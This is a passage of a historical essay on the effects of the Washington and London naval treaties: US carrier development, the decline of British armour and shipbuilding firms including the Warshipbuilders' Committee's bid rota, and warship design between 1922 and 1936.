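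Fleet Problem IX, held in January 1929, was the first major exercise for the two large carriers. *Saratoga* left the main fleet with one cruiser, approached the Panama Canal at high speed and launched a mock air attack. The U.S. Navy now describes the exercise as showing that fast carriers with large air groups could launch devastating attacks from beyond the horizon. *Langley*, which could make only 14 knots, was too slow for such an approach, so this lesson depended on having the big ships. But the umpires ruled *Saratoga* sunk later that day, which showed how vulnerable a carrier could be once the enemy found her.

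In two exercises in 1930, the navy treated a carrier with its cruisers and destroyers as a separate striking force. Officers in *Lexington* and *Saratoga* also reported that their workshops, near the stern, could not do precise work above about 22 knots. They wanted the shops farther forward and a third lift near the stern.

These lessons came too late for *Ranger*. The General Board had settled her basic design in 1927, before either large carrier entered service, and the budget cuts of 1930 ruled out the improvements the officers had suggested. But before *Ranger* was launched, the Board had decided that an effective carrier needed to be at least 20,000 tons, which led to *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*.

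### Would large carriers have come anyway?

The American navy would probably have built large carriers eventually. It had asked for them before the conference and already had detailed designs. Aircraft were also getting heavier, which favoured longer decks and larger hangars. A navy that had started with small carriers might have reached the General Board's 1932 conclusion too.

Without the treaty, the US Navy would probably have got its large carriers later, or started with smaller ones. Congress had not funded a large carrier before the treaty, and the navy was already short of money for its battleship programme. Even some supporters of naval aviation preferred small carriers. Rear Admiral William Moffett, who led the Bureau of Aeronautics, argued in the late 1920s that several small ships could operate more aircraft than the same tonnage in large ones. Without *Lexington* and *Saratoga*,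 the navy would have had much less evidence against this view.

The years after 1922 do not show exactly what would have happened without a treaty. Congress may have felt less need for new carriers because it had just paid for two very large ones, and the Board chose 13,800 tons because five ships of that size would use up the remaining allowance. *Yorktown*, the first American carrier of about 20,000 tons designed as one from the start, entered service ten years after *Saratoga*, so the conversions probably gained the navy ten years at most.

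The treaty probably gave the United States two large carriers several years early, though it did not create the type. Its limit on total tonnage then held back later ones. Carriers continued to develop throughout the building holiday, so their rapid production during the Second World War is not clear evidence of an overhang.

### Why the three main carrier navies benefited differently

The United States gained a great deal partly because its navy controlled its own aircraft and pilots. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the navy set up the Bureau of Aeronautics in August 1921, so aviators had their own department when the conversions began. From 1926, the law required carrier captains to have qualified as naval aviators or observers. Reeves had taken the observer's course as a captain. An officer who understood both ships and aircraft could change how a carrier worked and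 test the changes in fleet exercises.

Britain started with much more experience. By 1927 it had four carriers in service and was converting two more, according to the Senate committee's figures, while the United States had only *Langley*. But in 1918 the government had merged the naval air service into the new Royal Air Force, which took many of the navy's experienced airmen. The Admiralty ran the ships, while the Air Ministry was responsible for aircraft and much of the training. In 1937 the government agreed to return full control of carrier aviation to the Admiralty, and the transfer took until 1939.

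This arrangement left the Royal Navy with fewer senior officers who understood aviation and less control over the aircraft it received. British carriers had fewer aircraft partly for this reason, but also because *Courageous* and *Glorious* were much smaller than the American pair and British crews normally stored their aircraft in the hangar rather than on deck.

The treaty limits allowed Britain to replace its four old carriers, which all counted as experimental. But Britain had less money to spend, and replacement was less urgent because it already had several usable ships. Its next new carrier, *Ark Royal*, did not enter service until 1938.

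Japan's navy also controlled its own aviation. *Akagi* and *Kaga* took up 53,800 tons of Japan's 81,000-ton carrier allowance, a larger share than the two American conversions took of the American allowance. Each ship originally had three flight decks, one above another, so that aircraft could take off from several levels. The lower decks were too short for the heavier aircraft of the 1930s, so the navy rebuilt both ships with one long deck, finishing *Kaga* in 1935 and *Akagi* in 1938.

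Japan's next fast carriers, *Soryu* and *Hiryu*, were smaller than the converted *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Both conversions were still among Japan's six large carriers when it entered the war in 1941, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-005-2*.

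## British shipyards, armour firms and workers, 1922–1935

Between 1920 and the start of rearmament in 1936, British yards launched about 300,000 tons of naval vessels, or less than 20,000 tons a year. In the five years before the First World War they had averaged 135,000 tons a year, according to *Planning and Profits*. *Nelson* and *Rodney* were the only new battleships of the period. After they were finished in 1927, the warship yards had only smaller vessels to build.

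The Washington treaty put no limit on the number of cruisers, but Britain built only nineteen from 1922 to 1931. The royal dockyards built ten of them, John Brown and Fairfield built two each, and Vickers, Palmers, Cammell Laird, Beardmore and Hawthorn Leslie built one each. The private yards also built nineteen destroyers and fifteen submarines, and Vickers built twelve of the submarines. When rearmament began, the navy ordered five battleships within a year. These were worth almost as much to private firms as all the naval work they had received between February 1922 and September 1931.

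Tonnage understates how much these orders mattered. The labour in an 8,000-ton cruiser cost about twenty times as much as in a cargo ship of the same size. Between the wars, naval contracts made up a sixth of the tonnage John Brown launched at Clydebank but half of the yard's profits. Peebles (1986), in *Warshipbuilding on the Clyde, 1889-1939*, calculates that warships never exceeded 14.5 per cent of the tonnage launched on the river in any peacetime year, and that eight firms built nearly all of them. But those firms were the most technically advanced on the Clyde, and the warship builders also launched 29 per cent of its merchant tonnage between the wars.

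### What became of the firms

Coventry Ordnance Works closed first, in 1925. John Brown, Cammell Laird and Fairfield had set it up in 1905 to make finished naval guns, and it lost most of its orders at the armistice of 1918. That December Lionel Hichens, the chairman of Cammell Laird, asked the government to keep the works as a nucleus for future armaments. According to *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930*, he warned that he could hardly keep skilled staff with an empty order book. Cammell Laird's difficulties therefore began three years before the Washington conference.

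Armstrong-Whitworth, which built *Nelson*, paid no dividend from 1925 and merged its armaments business with Vickers's in 1927. Vickers men held most of the seats on the new board. In June 1927 the accountant Sir William Plender told the government that both firms had to keep making armaments if the country was to retain their skill and experience. The armed services regarded the merger scheme as a subsidy to the two companies and did not support it. Winston Churchill, by then Chancellor of the Exchequer, followed Plender's advice anyway, according to Arming All Sides' *Bailing Out the Private Sector* (2014).

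Beardmore had £4.2 million of orders in November 1921 and carried out only £11,000 worth of them. By 1924 its shipyard at Dalmuir was losing large sums. The Bank of England put £750,000 into the company in return for voting control and removed its chairman, Lord Invernairn, but the losses continued. In 1930 the owners sold the shipyard to be closed down. They kept the steel forge at Parkhead in Glasgow, which could still make armour and guns.

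Palmers, on the Tyne, failed in 1933, and its closure led to the Jarrow March, in which unemployed workers walked to London to protest. Cammell Laird survived as a shipbuilder but gave up independent steelmaking. Hichens said in 1929 that before the war the company had considered its armour shops empty if they handled less than about 6,000 tons a year, and that they now handled perhaps 200. That year Cammell Laird's steelworks joined those of Vickers and Vickers-Armstrong in the English Steel Corporation. John Brown, which in 1926 paid no dividend for the first time in fifty years, merged its steelworks with Thomas Firth's in December 1930 to form Firth-Brown.

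Vickers fared best. Its annual profit never fell below £400,000, and it paid a dividend of at least 4 per cent in all but three interwar years. Its results are therefore a poor guide to how the other firms fared, although historians have often used them as one.

### Why other work did not fill the gap

Merchant shipbuilding, the obvious substitute for warship work, had too many yards and too few orders. By 1923 Britain had about 200 more slipways than in 1913, and nearly thirty new shipbuilding firms had started since the war began. Shipowners had replaced their wartime losses in the boom of 1919–21, so they had young fleets and, once trade slackened, little cargo to carry. Before the war, foreign owners had bought about a quarter of the ships British yards sold, but yards in Japan, Scandinavia, Holland, France and the United States had since expanded. World output had fallen, and Britain's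 share of it was only two-thirds of what it had been.

The yards responded by cutting prices. A typical cargo ship that cost over £250,000 in 1920 was offered for less than £60,000 by 1926. Some of this fall reflected cheaper steel and labour after the boom, but many contracts lost money. John Brown lost £211,000 in total on 23 orders between 1922 and 1928. Lower prices created little new demand, because owners with idle ships had no use for more.

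Selling warships abroad would have made better use of the specialist plant, and the Treasury hoped that foreign orders would replace some of the cancelled British ones. However, countries with large navies had their own yards, and those without seldom bought large ships. The limits on capital ships also applied to the other major naval powers, which further reduced the market. *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments* (Packard, 2009) points out that British firms kept a large share of the world arms trade despite stronger competition. That trade, however, included very little work for makers of battleship armour and turrets.

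Several firms tried other products, though John Brown, Denny and Fairfield mostly stuck to ships. By 1925 Beardmore was making cars, motorcycles, diesel engines, locomotives and aircraft. Armstrong-Whitworth added locomotives to its cars and aircraft. Cammell Laird did well out of railway carriages and merged that business with the Vickers equivalent in 1929. But these sales were too small to pay for the slipways, forges and engine works that the firms had built to supply a navy.

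A firm's equipment limited what it could switch to making. Hadfields, a Sheffield maker of armour-piercing shells, had spent about £500,000 on machines that it said it could not adapt to any commercial product. A minister told Parliament in April 1925 that firms had converted some idle armament plant to commercial work and had used much of the rest for ships built or refitted since 1918 (Hansard (1925)). The MP who raised the matter complained that owners still had to pay local taxes on plant kept idle in case the government needed it.

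The companies' directors may have made things worse. *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930* finds that the boards of four steel and armaments firms aged together and rarely replaced members who died or retired. By 1928, John Brown's directors had served an average of 22 years. According to the article, they expected armaments to make them rich again and never seriously considered leaving the business, though it is doubtful that they had a real alternative. It is therefore hard to say how much better a younger board would have done. Sheffield did have one civilian success in stainless steel, which had grown out of prewar armaments research.

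### Paying firms to keep armour plant

In March 1922 an Admiralty minister told the Commons that the government had paid armament firms no subsidies since the armistice (Hansard (1922)). That month the Admiralty made its first agreement of the holiday to preserve capacity. Hadfields and Firth, the two remaining makers of large armour-piercing shells, promised to keep their plant and trained men, with a minimum weekly output, until the end of 1925. In return Hadfields would receive five-eighths of the navy's orders and Firth three-eighths. They renewed the agreement for five years in 1926.

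The Admiralty found it harder to get larger sums. In 1924 it proposed adding £5 million to the navy estimates to provide work for the yards and reduce unemployment. The Treasury cut the sum by two-thirds and refused to repeat the funding.

Ernle Chatfield, by 1925 the Controller of the Navy and so responsible for its ships and equipment, then negotiated an agreement with the armour makers. They would keep enough plant and skilled staff to produce a set quantity of armour each year and would remain available for experimental work. The Admiralty promised to buy only from them, provided price, quality and delivery were satisfactory. It would divide its small orders among them and pay more per ton to cover some of the cost of idle equipment.

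Chatfield tried to keep the arrangement quiet and told the government's own supply planners about it only in guarded terms. But in November 1926 William Bridgeman, the First Lord of the Admiralty, told the Commons that each manufacturer was receiving a share of the orders at prices that allowed for the cost of making small quantities (Hansard (1926)). The next March, an MP objected to supporting five armour plants that the country did not need. Bridgeman replied that the Admiralty paid only for armour it had ordered, and that the country should be congratulated on keeping the plant so cheaply (Hansard (1927)).

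Accounts differ on how much the Admiralty paid firms to maintain armour capacity. For 1925, *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930* lists £41,365 for Cammell Laird, £49,078 for John Brown and £86,000 each for Vickers and Armstrong-Whitworth, about £262,000 in all. In the financial year ending in March 1929, the Admiralty paid £89,997, spread over that year's orders (Hansard (1929)). *Planning and Profits* mentions only a payment of £60,000 in 1929, when the navy ordered no armour.

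The last two figures probably refer to different years. The £89,997 covers a period that ended in March and included actual orders, so the payment made without any orders most likely belongs to the following financial year. John Brown's chairman, Lord Aberconway, said in 1930 that the Admiralty had ordered less than 50 tons of armour the year before, which is consistent with orders almost stopping in 1929. The minister's answer to Parliament is the better evidence for the year to March 1929.

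It is less clear when the payments ended. *Planning and Profits* says that the Treasury protested after the Auditor-General discovered the scheme, which collapsed after the £60,000 payment. The Sheffield article says that the Admiralty and the armour makers renewed their agreement every year into the 1930s. *After 'The Arsenal of the World'*, a conference paper on Sheffield between 1930 and 1945, says that subsidies for plant continued throughout the decade, but it describes several agreements together, including those for shells.

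A premium on each order brings in nothing when there are no orders, so the premium may have ended while the promise to keep plant and buy only from the existing makers continued. This is a guess, but it would reconcile the accounts. The government probably went on supporting some armament plant in the 1930s, but it is unclear from these sources how long it paid for armour capacity specifically.

Despite the agreement, mergers had reduced the five armour makers to three by the end of 1930. The agreement may still have helped to preserve the equipment, since the three remaining firms had almost no other reason to keep it.

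### The destroyer rota and the Warshipbuilders' Committee

The government gave private shipyards less help than it gave the armour works. In March 1930 the First Lord, A. V. Alexander, said that the Admiralty had taken steps to maintain plant for armaments but had never taken special steps for private yards (Hansard (1930)). By then, the yards had been secretly sharing out naval work among themselves for more than three years.

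In 1926 senior directors of the warship-building firms began to meet at the Hotel Cecil in London. Their group, the Warshipbuilders' Committee, had fifteen members, including every large private warship yard. They feared that underbidding each other for so few orders would bankrupt them. Late that year they agreed on a three-year rota for destroyer orders. They drew lots for places in the queue, and the firm whose turn it was would submit the lowest price, set at about 10 per cent above cost.

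At first the rota did not bring firms large profits. Fairfield lost £1,375 on one order, and John Brown lost almost £10,000 on a pair of destroyers. The rota also did not save the weakest firms. Beardmore and Palmers were among the first six firms drawn by lot, but both had failed by the end of 1933.

The committee extended the scheme in 1930, when it learned that the Admiralty was inviting the Belfast firm Harland & Wolff to bid for cruisers. It persuaded Harland & Wolff to join and drew up a rota for cruisers, aircraft carriers and other large vessels worth more than £600,000. It also divided the firms by region so that no district would go without work. Members now used code names for one another, but someone wrote the real names beside the codes on several letters.

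An undated record of bids for new engines for the battleship *Warspite* shows how the firms fixed a price. Eight firms prepared honest estimates, which averaged about £407,900. They added 10 per cent, and Parsons, whose turn it was to win, bid £448,700. John Brown had the lowest estimate, £387,600, but agreed to bid £459,000. The other losers also bid more than Parsons, and had a handwritten instruction to "add hundreds" so that their figures would look less rounded.

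The method still rewarded efficiency to some degree. Because the price depended on the average estimate, John Brown would have made about £61,000 if its turn had come, while Cammell Laird, with the highest estimate, would have lost £12,000. But the navy no longer benefited from the lowest estimate.

Some historians think the Admiralty helped to draw up the destroyer rota, and others think it knew nothing of it until a Royal Commission investigated the arms trade in 1935. *Planning and Profits* argues that Chatfield probably approved of the first rota, because he was looking for ways to keep the same firms alive, but that the committee later hid its activities from the Admiralty. The evidence for his approval is circumstantial. Members seem to have destroyed most of the committee's papers, and fire badly damaged the largest surviving set. The Admiralty had the right to inspect the firms' accounts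 but did not use it between 1929 and 1940.

The rota of destroyer orders could keep shipyards open, and it gave work to platers, riveters and turbine makers. But destroyers had no thick armour or heavy turrets, so the rota did nothing to preserve the armour and turret shops, which a navy would find hardest to replace.

### Closing yards

Shipbuilders also responded to the shortage of work by closing yards. In 1930, 46 firms led by the Clyde shipbuilder Sir James Lithgow formed National Shipbuilders Security. The company bought yards from willing owners, cleared the sites and barred anyone from building ships there, usually for forty years. Its members paid for this with 1 per cent of the price of every contract, and a Bank of England subsidiary offered to guarantee £1 million of loans.

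Its first major purchase was Beardmore's yard at Dalmuir, which had thirteen building berths and could in theory build over 100,000 tons of shipping. The company paid £209,000 for the yard, although its scrap value was barely £30,000. The high price suited the Bank of England, which had its own money in Beardmore. Within about eighteen months the company had closed 82 berths around the country, with a combined capacity of 491,000 tons.

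Closing yards was a sensible way for merchant shipbuilders to raise prices, but it permanently deprived the Admiralty of plant it might need in a war. Nearly all members of the Warshipbuilders' Committee supported the scheme, and the minutes of the Beardmore sale contain no discussion of whether the country might need the yard for warships. Paxton (2017), in *An examination of the decline of shipbuilding on the North-East Coast*, argues that the closures came too late to prevent heavy losses across the industry.

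A yard that closed in this way was much harder to reopen than one that had run out of orders. An owner could bring an idle slipway back into use after a few months of repairs, but the new owners of Dalmuir were legally bound not to build ships there.

### The survey of 1933

In March 1933 the Principal Supply Officers' Committee, which planned Britain's wartime supplies, compared the condition of twelve private armaments firms with their position in 1914. Coventry Ordnance Works, the London Small Arms Company and the Darlington Forge were out of business, and Armstrong-Whitworth was now part of Vickers. Birmingham Small Arms no longer did armament work. Firth and Hadfields had only small shell orders, and the Projectile Company had practically none. John Brown no longer made gun forgings, Cammell Laird's capacity was "vastly reduced", and Beardmore had kept only a nucleus, with a few small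 orders for naval guns. The committee considered Vickers the only firm left that could take large orders of every kind.

Another paper from the same month listed the firms that could make each part of a warship.

| Part of the ship | Firms listed in 1933 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Hulls | John Brown, Fairfield, Scott, Yarrow, Hawthorn Leslie, Palmers, Swan Hunter, Vickers-Armstrong, Cammell Laird, Thornycroft, White | 11 |
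| Engines | All of the above except Swan Hunter, with Beardmore, Parsons and Wallsend | 13 |
| Armour | Beardmore, Firth-Brown, English Steel Corporation | 3 |
| Guns | Vickers-Armstrong, Beardmore | 2 |
| Turret gun mountings | Vickers-Armstrong | 1 |
| Transferable gun mountings | Vickers-Armstrong, Harland & Wolff | 2 |

Britain still had plenty of firms making hulls and engines, which civilian customers also bought. It had far fewer making armour and guns, and only one making turrets. One would expect this pattern if the loss of naval orders caused most of the decline, although even before the war only a few firms could make a battleship's turrets.

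The lists count firms, however, and a merger can remove a firm without removing its machinery. Packard argues that the reorganisation left Britain with fewer manufacturers but a modernised and fairly efficient core from which to expand. *Planning and Profits* objects that Packard generalises from Vickers, the strongest company. They can both be right, since Vickers may have run its plant better after absorbing Armstrong-Whitworth even though the navy now depended on it for every turret. The shortages of the late 1930s were worst in guns, mountings and armour.

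The survey also includes losses unrelated to the naval treaties. Two of the twelve firms had made rifles, which the army stopped buying for other reasons.

### The workers

The skilled workforce began to break up before the treaty. In Sheffield about 40,000 people were unemployed in late 1921, and manufacturers had been counting on the new battlecruisers to employ many of them. Vickers had kept a large expert staff after the war in the hope of new orders. Once the treaty ended that hope, the company moved as many men as it could to civilian work and then dismissed others, in what its historian calls "a very large reduction".

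Shipyard unemployment rose from almost a third at the end of 1923 to above 40 per cent in October 1929, according to *Planning and Profits*, which calls this the peak. That date seems too early, because merchant shipbuilding almost stopped only after the financial crisis of 1931. In July 1931 a minister refused to help the shipbuilders with cash or credit because so many merchant ships were already idle (Hansard (1931)).

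These figures cover the whole industry, so they do not show how many specialists the navy lost. The royal dockyards were a partial exception, with a fairly steady workforce after the cuts of the early 1920s, as Alexander told the Commons in 1930. This was partly because the Admiralty favoured them. It had to pay their overheads whether or not they had ships to build, so building a cruiser there added less to its spending than ordering one from a private firm.

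J. Howden Hume, president of the Institution of Engineers and Shipbuilders in Scotland, warned in 1925 that young men were no longer coming forward as apprentices. He said that naval contracts had let yards keep highly skilled technical staff, who also helped design the best passenger ships, and that the treaty had put them on unemployment relief (Evening Post (1925)). He wanted the government to speed up the warships that the treaty still allowed. Hume spoke for an industry seeking orders, and young men had reason to avoid shipbuilding even without a treaty. But his point about apprentices matters more in the long term than the number of dismissals, because a dismissed plater could return within a few years, while a boy who had entered another trade would need training from the start.

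Building *Nelson* and *Rodney* gave some men a few more years of practice. When Cammell Laird received the order for *Rodney* in November 1922, Hichens told shareholders he was not sure whether this was fortunate or unfortunate, but he thought the work worth having at the right price because it would help the Birkenhead yard. John Brown's Atlas Works in Sheffield made some of *Rodney*'s heavy armour. Both ships carried 16-inch guns in triple turrets, a size and arrangement new to the Royal Navy, so gun and mounting makers had to learn new skills as well as keep old ones.

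They had little later work on which to use this experience. John Brown's official history records almost nothing important at the Atlas Works in the 1920s apart from *Rodney*'s armour. An apprentice who was sixteen when work on *Nelson* and *Rodney* began would have been about thirty when Britain laid down its next battleships in 1937. If he had stayed in the trade, he would have spent most of those years on cruisers, destroyers or liners.

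Firms made some effort to keep their most valuable experts. When Major Strang, an authority on armaments technology, resigned from Firth's board in March 1930, the company retained him as a consultant at £500 a year. A consultant could preserve much of the knowledge of how to harden a shell, but he could not keep a workshop in practice. Government buyers worried most about the scattering of the companies' research and production specialists and the loss of their records and traditions.

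### How much of the decline the treaty caused

Peebles makes the strongest case for blaming the loss of warship orders. He concludes from the Clyde yards' accounts that the shortage of naval contracts was the main cause of the yards' severe financial difficulties by 1931. They had struggled to find profitable work for their warship facilities even when merchant orders were fairly plentiful. Only Beardmore failed, but Peebles doubts that many of the others would have survived if rearmament had not been approaching.

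The treaty was only one cause of the shortage of naval orders. The end of the war and Treasury cuts account for most of the fall in Britain's naval spending. Spending fell from £156.5 million in 1919–20 to £80.8 million in 1921–22, before the treaty could have had much effect. It fell again to £56.2 million in 1922–23 and then stayed between about £52 million and £60 million until 1931.

The Treasury also blocked ships that the treaty allowed. In the mid-1920s the Admiralty calculated that it needed 46 new cruisers within ten years to replace old ones and protect trade with the Far East. The Treasury estimated that these plans would add £25 million a year to the naval budget by 1928. Churchill told the Prime Minister that there was little prospect of war with a major naval power for twenty years, and nearly the whole Cabinet agreed with him. After senior naval officers threatened in 1925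 to resign, the government settled on seven cruisers over two years, six fewer than the Admiralty had asked for, and private yards received three of the seven.

Under Beatty's plan for slow replacement, which the treaty ruled out, Britain would have started four battleships between 1925 and 1929, totalling 140,000 tons at the treaty's maximum size. From 1922 to 1931, Britain built 27 fewer cruisers than the Admiralty's ten-year target. By a rough estimate, ordering half of those missing cruisers, at 10,000 tons each, would have given the yards nearly as much tonnage to build as Beatty's battleships. The Admiralty may have inflated its target to bargain, but the Treasury's decisions probably mattered about as much to hull builders in the 1920s as the treaty did.

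The treaty mattered much more to the armour and mounting makers, because cruisers needed relatively little armour and no 16-inch turrets. In October 1921 John Brown had received an order for 9,700 tons of armour for the new battlecruisers, enough to keep its plant busy for two years, and Cammell Laird was planning to spend £250,000 on modernising its own armour department. Both lost this work because of the conference. The armour business had already been declining before the treaty, which prevented the recovery that the battlecruisers would have brought. John Brown's managers had concluded in March 1919 that they could no longer rely on armour, and in 1920 the company offered its plant to the government because it had no further use for it.

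The slump in merchant shipping explains more of the trouble in the shipyards than in the armour works. Yards that had never built a warship also lost money and closed, and Paxton dates the start of British shipbuilding's decline to before 1914. In a better market, firms such as John Brown and Fairfield could have kept their slipways and engine works busy with liners, but there would still have been no civilian customers for battleship armour.

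In 1919, before the treaty, the government assumed that there would be no major war for ten years, which helped the Treasury to resist the Admiralty. It renewed this assumption repeatedly until 1932. Dropping it did not bring a rush of orders, because money was still short and the treaties remained in force. Packard adds that the war had also damaged the specialist firms' standing with the government. Ordinary engineering companies had produced munitions in huge quantities, so officials thought they could rely on them again, though this was much more realistic for shells than for battleship turrets.

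The fleet's age also limits how much the treaty can explain. Most of Britain's larger ships were still fairly new in 1922, and *Planning and Profits* considers it unlikely that the navy would have replaced them before the 1930s without an agreement. But the Cabinet had approved four battlecruisers in 1921, when the fleet was younger still, because the United States and Japan were building capital ships. If those countries had continued, Britain might well have ordered more.

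By the early 1930s Britain's older capital ships were due for replacement, so the fleet's youth no longer explained the lack of orders. The London treaty had postponed the eight capital ships that Britain could otherwise have started between 1931 and the end of 1935. The treaties therefore probably harmed the armour and turret makers more in those five years than in the 1920s, although the government might have delayed some of the ships anyway because of the financial crisis of 1931.

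## What designers worked on while no battleships were built

Unlike armour works, design offices could turn to other ships when battleship orders stopped. Between 1922 and 1936, British, American and Japanese naval designers drew cruisers and destroyers, rebuilt old battleships and sketched new ones that nobody ordered. The British also finished two new battleships.

### Who designed warships

The professional staff of Britain's Director of Naval Construction came from the Royal Corps of Naval Constructors, whose members trained at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich and then moved between the Admiralty and the dockyards. The corps was small and took few recruits in most years. D'Eyncourt, who was Director until 1924, pressed for better pay and recognition for corps members, as his correspondence in the National Maritime Museum's *Papers relating to the Royal Corps of Naval Constructors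 1914-24* shows.

American constructors took a postgraduate course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked for the navy's Bureau of Construction and Repair. Other bureaus handled guns and engines, so several bureaus worked on each design. In November 1908, for example, Construction and Repair sent its first sketches of a battleship with 14-inch guns to the other bureaus, and two versions then went to the General Board for review, according to Shipscribe. Peeks (2015), in *The Cavalry of the Fleet*, finds that before 1922 a single forceful man could dominate the British Admiralty, while in Washington the General Board and the Naval War College kept modifying the navy's ideas.

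Japanese warship designs came from the Navy Technical Department. Yuzuru Hiraga led its designers until 1925, when Kikuo Fujimoto replaced him. Warship Projects' *Yamato class genesis* (2018) credits Fujimoto with most of the novel ships that followed, including the Fubuki-class destroyers and the Mogami-class cruisers. Hiraga was more cautious and had a reputation for refusing the naval staff's demands for extra weapons.

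The sizes of the three staffs are hard to compare because each relied on draughtsmen in the yards to turn an official design into thousands of working drawings. The central offices were small by comparison, so a government could keep its battleship designers for far less than the cost of one armour plant.

Young designers learned by doing calculations under older ones. In Britain they could also consult the Ship's Cover, a file the department kept on each class that recorded much of the reasoning behind its design. The gap in battleship building was also short compared with a career. Stanley Goodall, for example, who became Director of Naval Construction in 1936, had joined the corps before the First World War.

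In *The Ship Design Department and the Chief Designer*, Taji (1930) told Japanese shipbuilders that their warship and merchant ship design departments badly needed improvement. He recommended more scientific research and discussed how to train chief designers.

### *Nelson* and *Rodney*

The four battlecruisers that Britain cancelled in 1922 would each have carried nine 16-inch guns at about 32 knots. *Nelson* and *Rodney* had the same number of guns and similarly thick side armour but had to weigh about 13,000 tons less, so the designers gave up speed. The two ships had 45,000 horsepower, compared with 160,000 in the battlecruisers, and could make 23 knots.

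They also put all three turrets ahead of the bridge. The magazines needed the thickest armour, and grouping them together shortened the part of the ship it had to cover. The belt, the armour along the ship's side, was 14 inches thick and sloped, so a falling shell would hit it at a glancing angle and have to get through more steel.

Both ships weighed about 34,000 tons, some 1,000 tons below the limit, because the designers had been so anxious not to exceed it. Some of their choices worked badly. The triple turrets took years to make reliable, and the blast from the third turret could damage the bridge when its guns pointed towards the stern. The Admiralty had chosen a fairly light shell fired at high velocity, which wore out the gun barrels quickly. American and Japanese designers had no new battleship on which to test their own choices.

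### What 1,000 tons was worth

A designer working to a weight limit divides the total weight among a few large groups. The table gives an illustrative weight budget in round numbers for a ship like *Nelson*, and shows what the designer would have to give up to save 1,000 tons in each group.

| Group | Tons | What a saving of 1,000 tons would require |
|---|---|---|
| Hull structure | 14,000 | A hull about 7 per cent lighter |
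| Armour | 10,000 | About 1.4 inches off the armoured deck, or 5.6 inches off the belt |
| Guns, mountings and ammunition | 7,000 | Removing one of the three turrets, which would save more than 1,000 tons |
| Machinery | 2,500 | About 40 per cent less power, costing some 3.5 knots |
| Equipment, crew and stores | 1,500 | Leaving two-thirds of it ashore |

The armour figures follow from the weight of steel, about 41 pounds per square foot for each inch of thickness. An armoured deck 380 feet long and 100 feet wide weighs nearly 700 tons per inch of thickness, while a belt of the same length and 13 feet deep, on both sides of the ship, weighs only about 180. Thickening the deck to protect against bombs and long-range shells therefore added much more weight than thickening the belt by the same amount.

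The speed figure is based on the rough rule that the power a ship needs rises with the cube of its speed. A ship with 60 per cent of its original power keeps about 84 per cent of its speed, so 23 knots becomes a little over 19. By the same rule, adding the last few knots takes much more power.

A designer must also consider where the weight goes, because weight high in the ship makes her less stable. When the American battleship *South Dakota* later needed a conning tower one level taller than her sisters', the designers left out two of her 5-inch gun mounts to compensate, according to Haze Gray.

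Using lighter components was a safer way to save weight than thinning the hull plating, which was tempting because it did not reduce a ship's guns, armour or speed. If engineers could produce the same power from machinery that was 10 per cent lighter, the designer had 250 tons to use elsewhere.

### Paper battleships and real explosions

Replacement battleships were due from 1931, so designers began drawing them in the late 1920s. The British sketched ships with guns ranging from 12 to 16 inches. In Japan, Hiraga and Fujimoto worked on rival designs. Warshipsresearch's *Japanese battleship design by Yuzuru Hiraga as replacement of the Kongo* (2026) describes a 1929 version of Hiraga's design with ten 16-inch guns, 80,000 horsepower and a speed of 26.5 knots. It gives the displacement as 35,000 to 39,200 tons, presumably depending on the load.

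On paper, Hiraga's ship had one more heavy gun than *Nelson* and was 3.5 knots faster at about the same standard displacement. She was never built, so her actual weight was never checked. Designers practised their calculations on such studies but could not learn from them whether their estimates were too optimistic. The London Treaty then removed any immediate use for the studies, although Hiraga later joined the team that designed the *Yamato*.

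Trials against old and unfinished hulls gave designers something closer to real experience. In November 1924 the US Navy tested the unfinished battleship *Washington* with bombs, torpedoes and gunfire. She survived several underwater explosions before other battleships sank her with 14-inch shells. Britain used the old battleship *Monarch* in similar trials and sank her in 1925. In 1931, after the London Treaty had retired more ships, Britain fired on *Emperor of India* and set off explosive charges in *Marlborough*.

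Japan's most important trial, in 1924, used *Tosa*, the sister ship of *Kaga*. A heavy shell fell short, travelled under water and went through the hull beneath the armour belt. Japanese engineers then developed shells designed to do this, and protection against them. After the Second World War, the US Naval Technical Mission to Japan examined this work. Its report, reprinted in part in *Japanese Research and Development* (1948), found that Japanese designers trusted their formulas for underwater bulkhead thickness because they had based them on full-scale experiments as well as models.

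Navies had fired at old ships before, but they rarely got to destroy a modern one. The treaty prevented the completion of hulls such as *Washington* and *Tosa*, which made them available for testing. Designers learned things from these tests that they probably would not have learned if steady building had continued.

### Rebuilt battleships and cruisers

Rebuilding gave designers work on existing battleships, but with a few exceptions the Washington Treaty barred them from changing the side armour or the number, size and general type of mounting of the main guns. Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* describes how Japan started in 1924 with *Haruna*, a Kongo-class battlecruiser. The extra deck armour and anti-torpedo bulges slowed her and her sisters, and in 1931 the navy reclassified three of them as battleships.

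At London in 1930, the powers informally agreed to allow more extensive changes. Japan rebuilt *Fuso* and *Yamashiro* between 1930 and 1935, then its other battleships, and rebuilt the three active Kongos a second time. Osprey Publishing doubts how much the added armour could achieve on hulls from about 1910. The work was still demanding practice for designers, who had to fit new weights and equipment into a ship without upsetting her balance.

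British rebuilding also showed how far machinery had advanced. The new boilers and turbines fitted to *Warspite* in the mid-1930s weighed well over 1,000 tons less than her original machinery and produced slightly more power. A new ship could be designed to take full advantage of a weight saving like this.

Designing a 10,000-ton cruiser posed much the same problem as designing a 35,000-ton battleship, and navies built enough cruisers for designers to learn from their mistakes. The first American ones, *Pensacola* and *Salt Lake City*, came out roughly 900 tons under the limit because their designers had sacrificed armour that the ships could have carried. Japanese cruisers came out too heavy. Japan declared the Mogami class at 8,500 tons, but the ships displaced about 11,000.

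Cruisers lacked a battleship's heavy turrets and thick armor belt, but designers did much the same work on both types, estimating weights, calculating stability and negotiating with gunnery officers.

### The capsizing of *Tomozuru*

The London Treaty's limits on destroyers did not cover warships of 600 tons or less. Japan's naval staff therefore asked for a torpedo boat below that size, armed almost as heavily as a destroyer. Kobayashi, in *Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, lists the requirements: three 12.7-centimetre guns, four torpedo tubes, a speed of 30 knots and a range of 3,000 miles. To save weight, the designers used light alloys and a good deal of welding.

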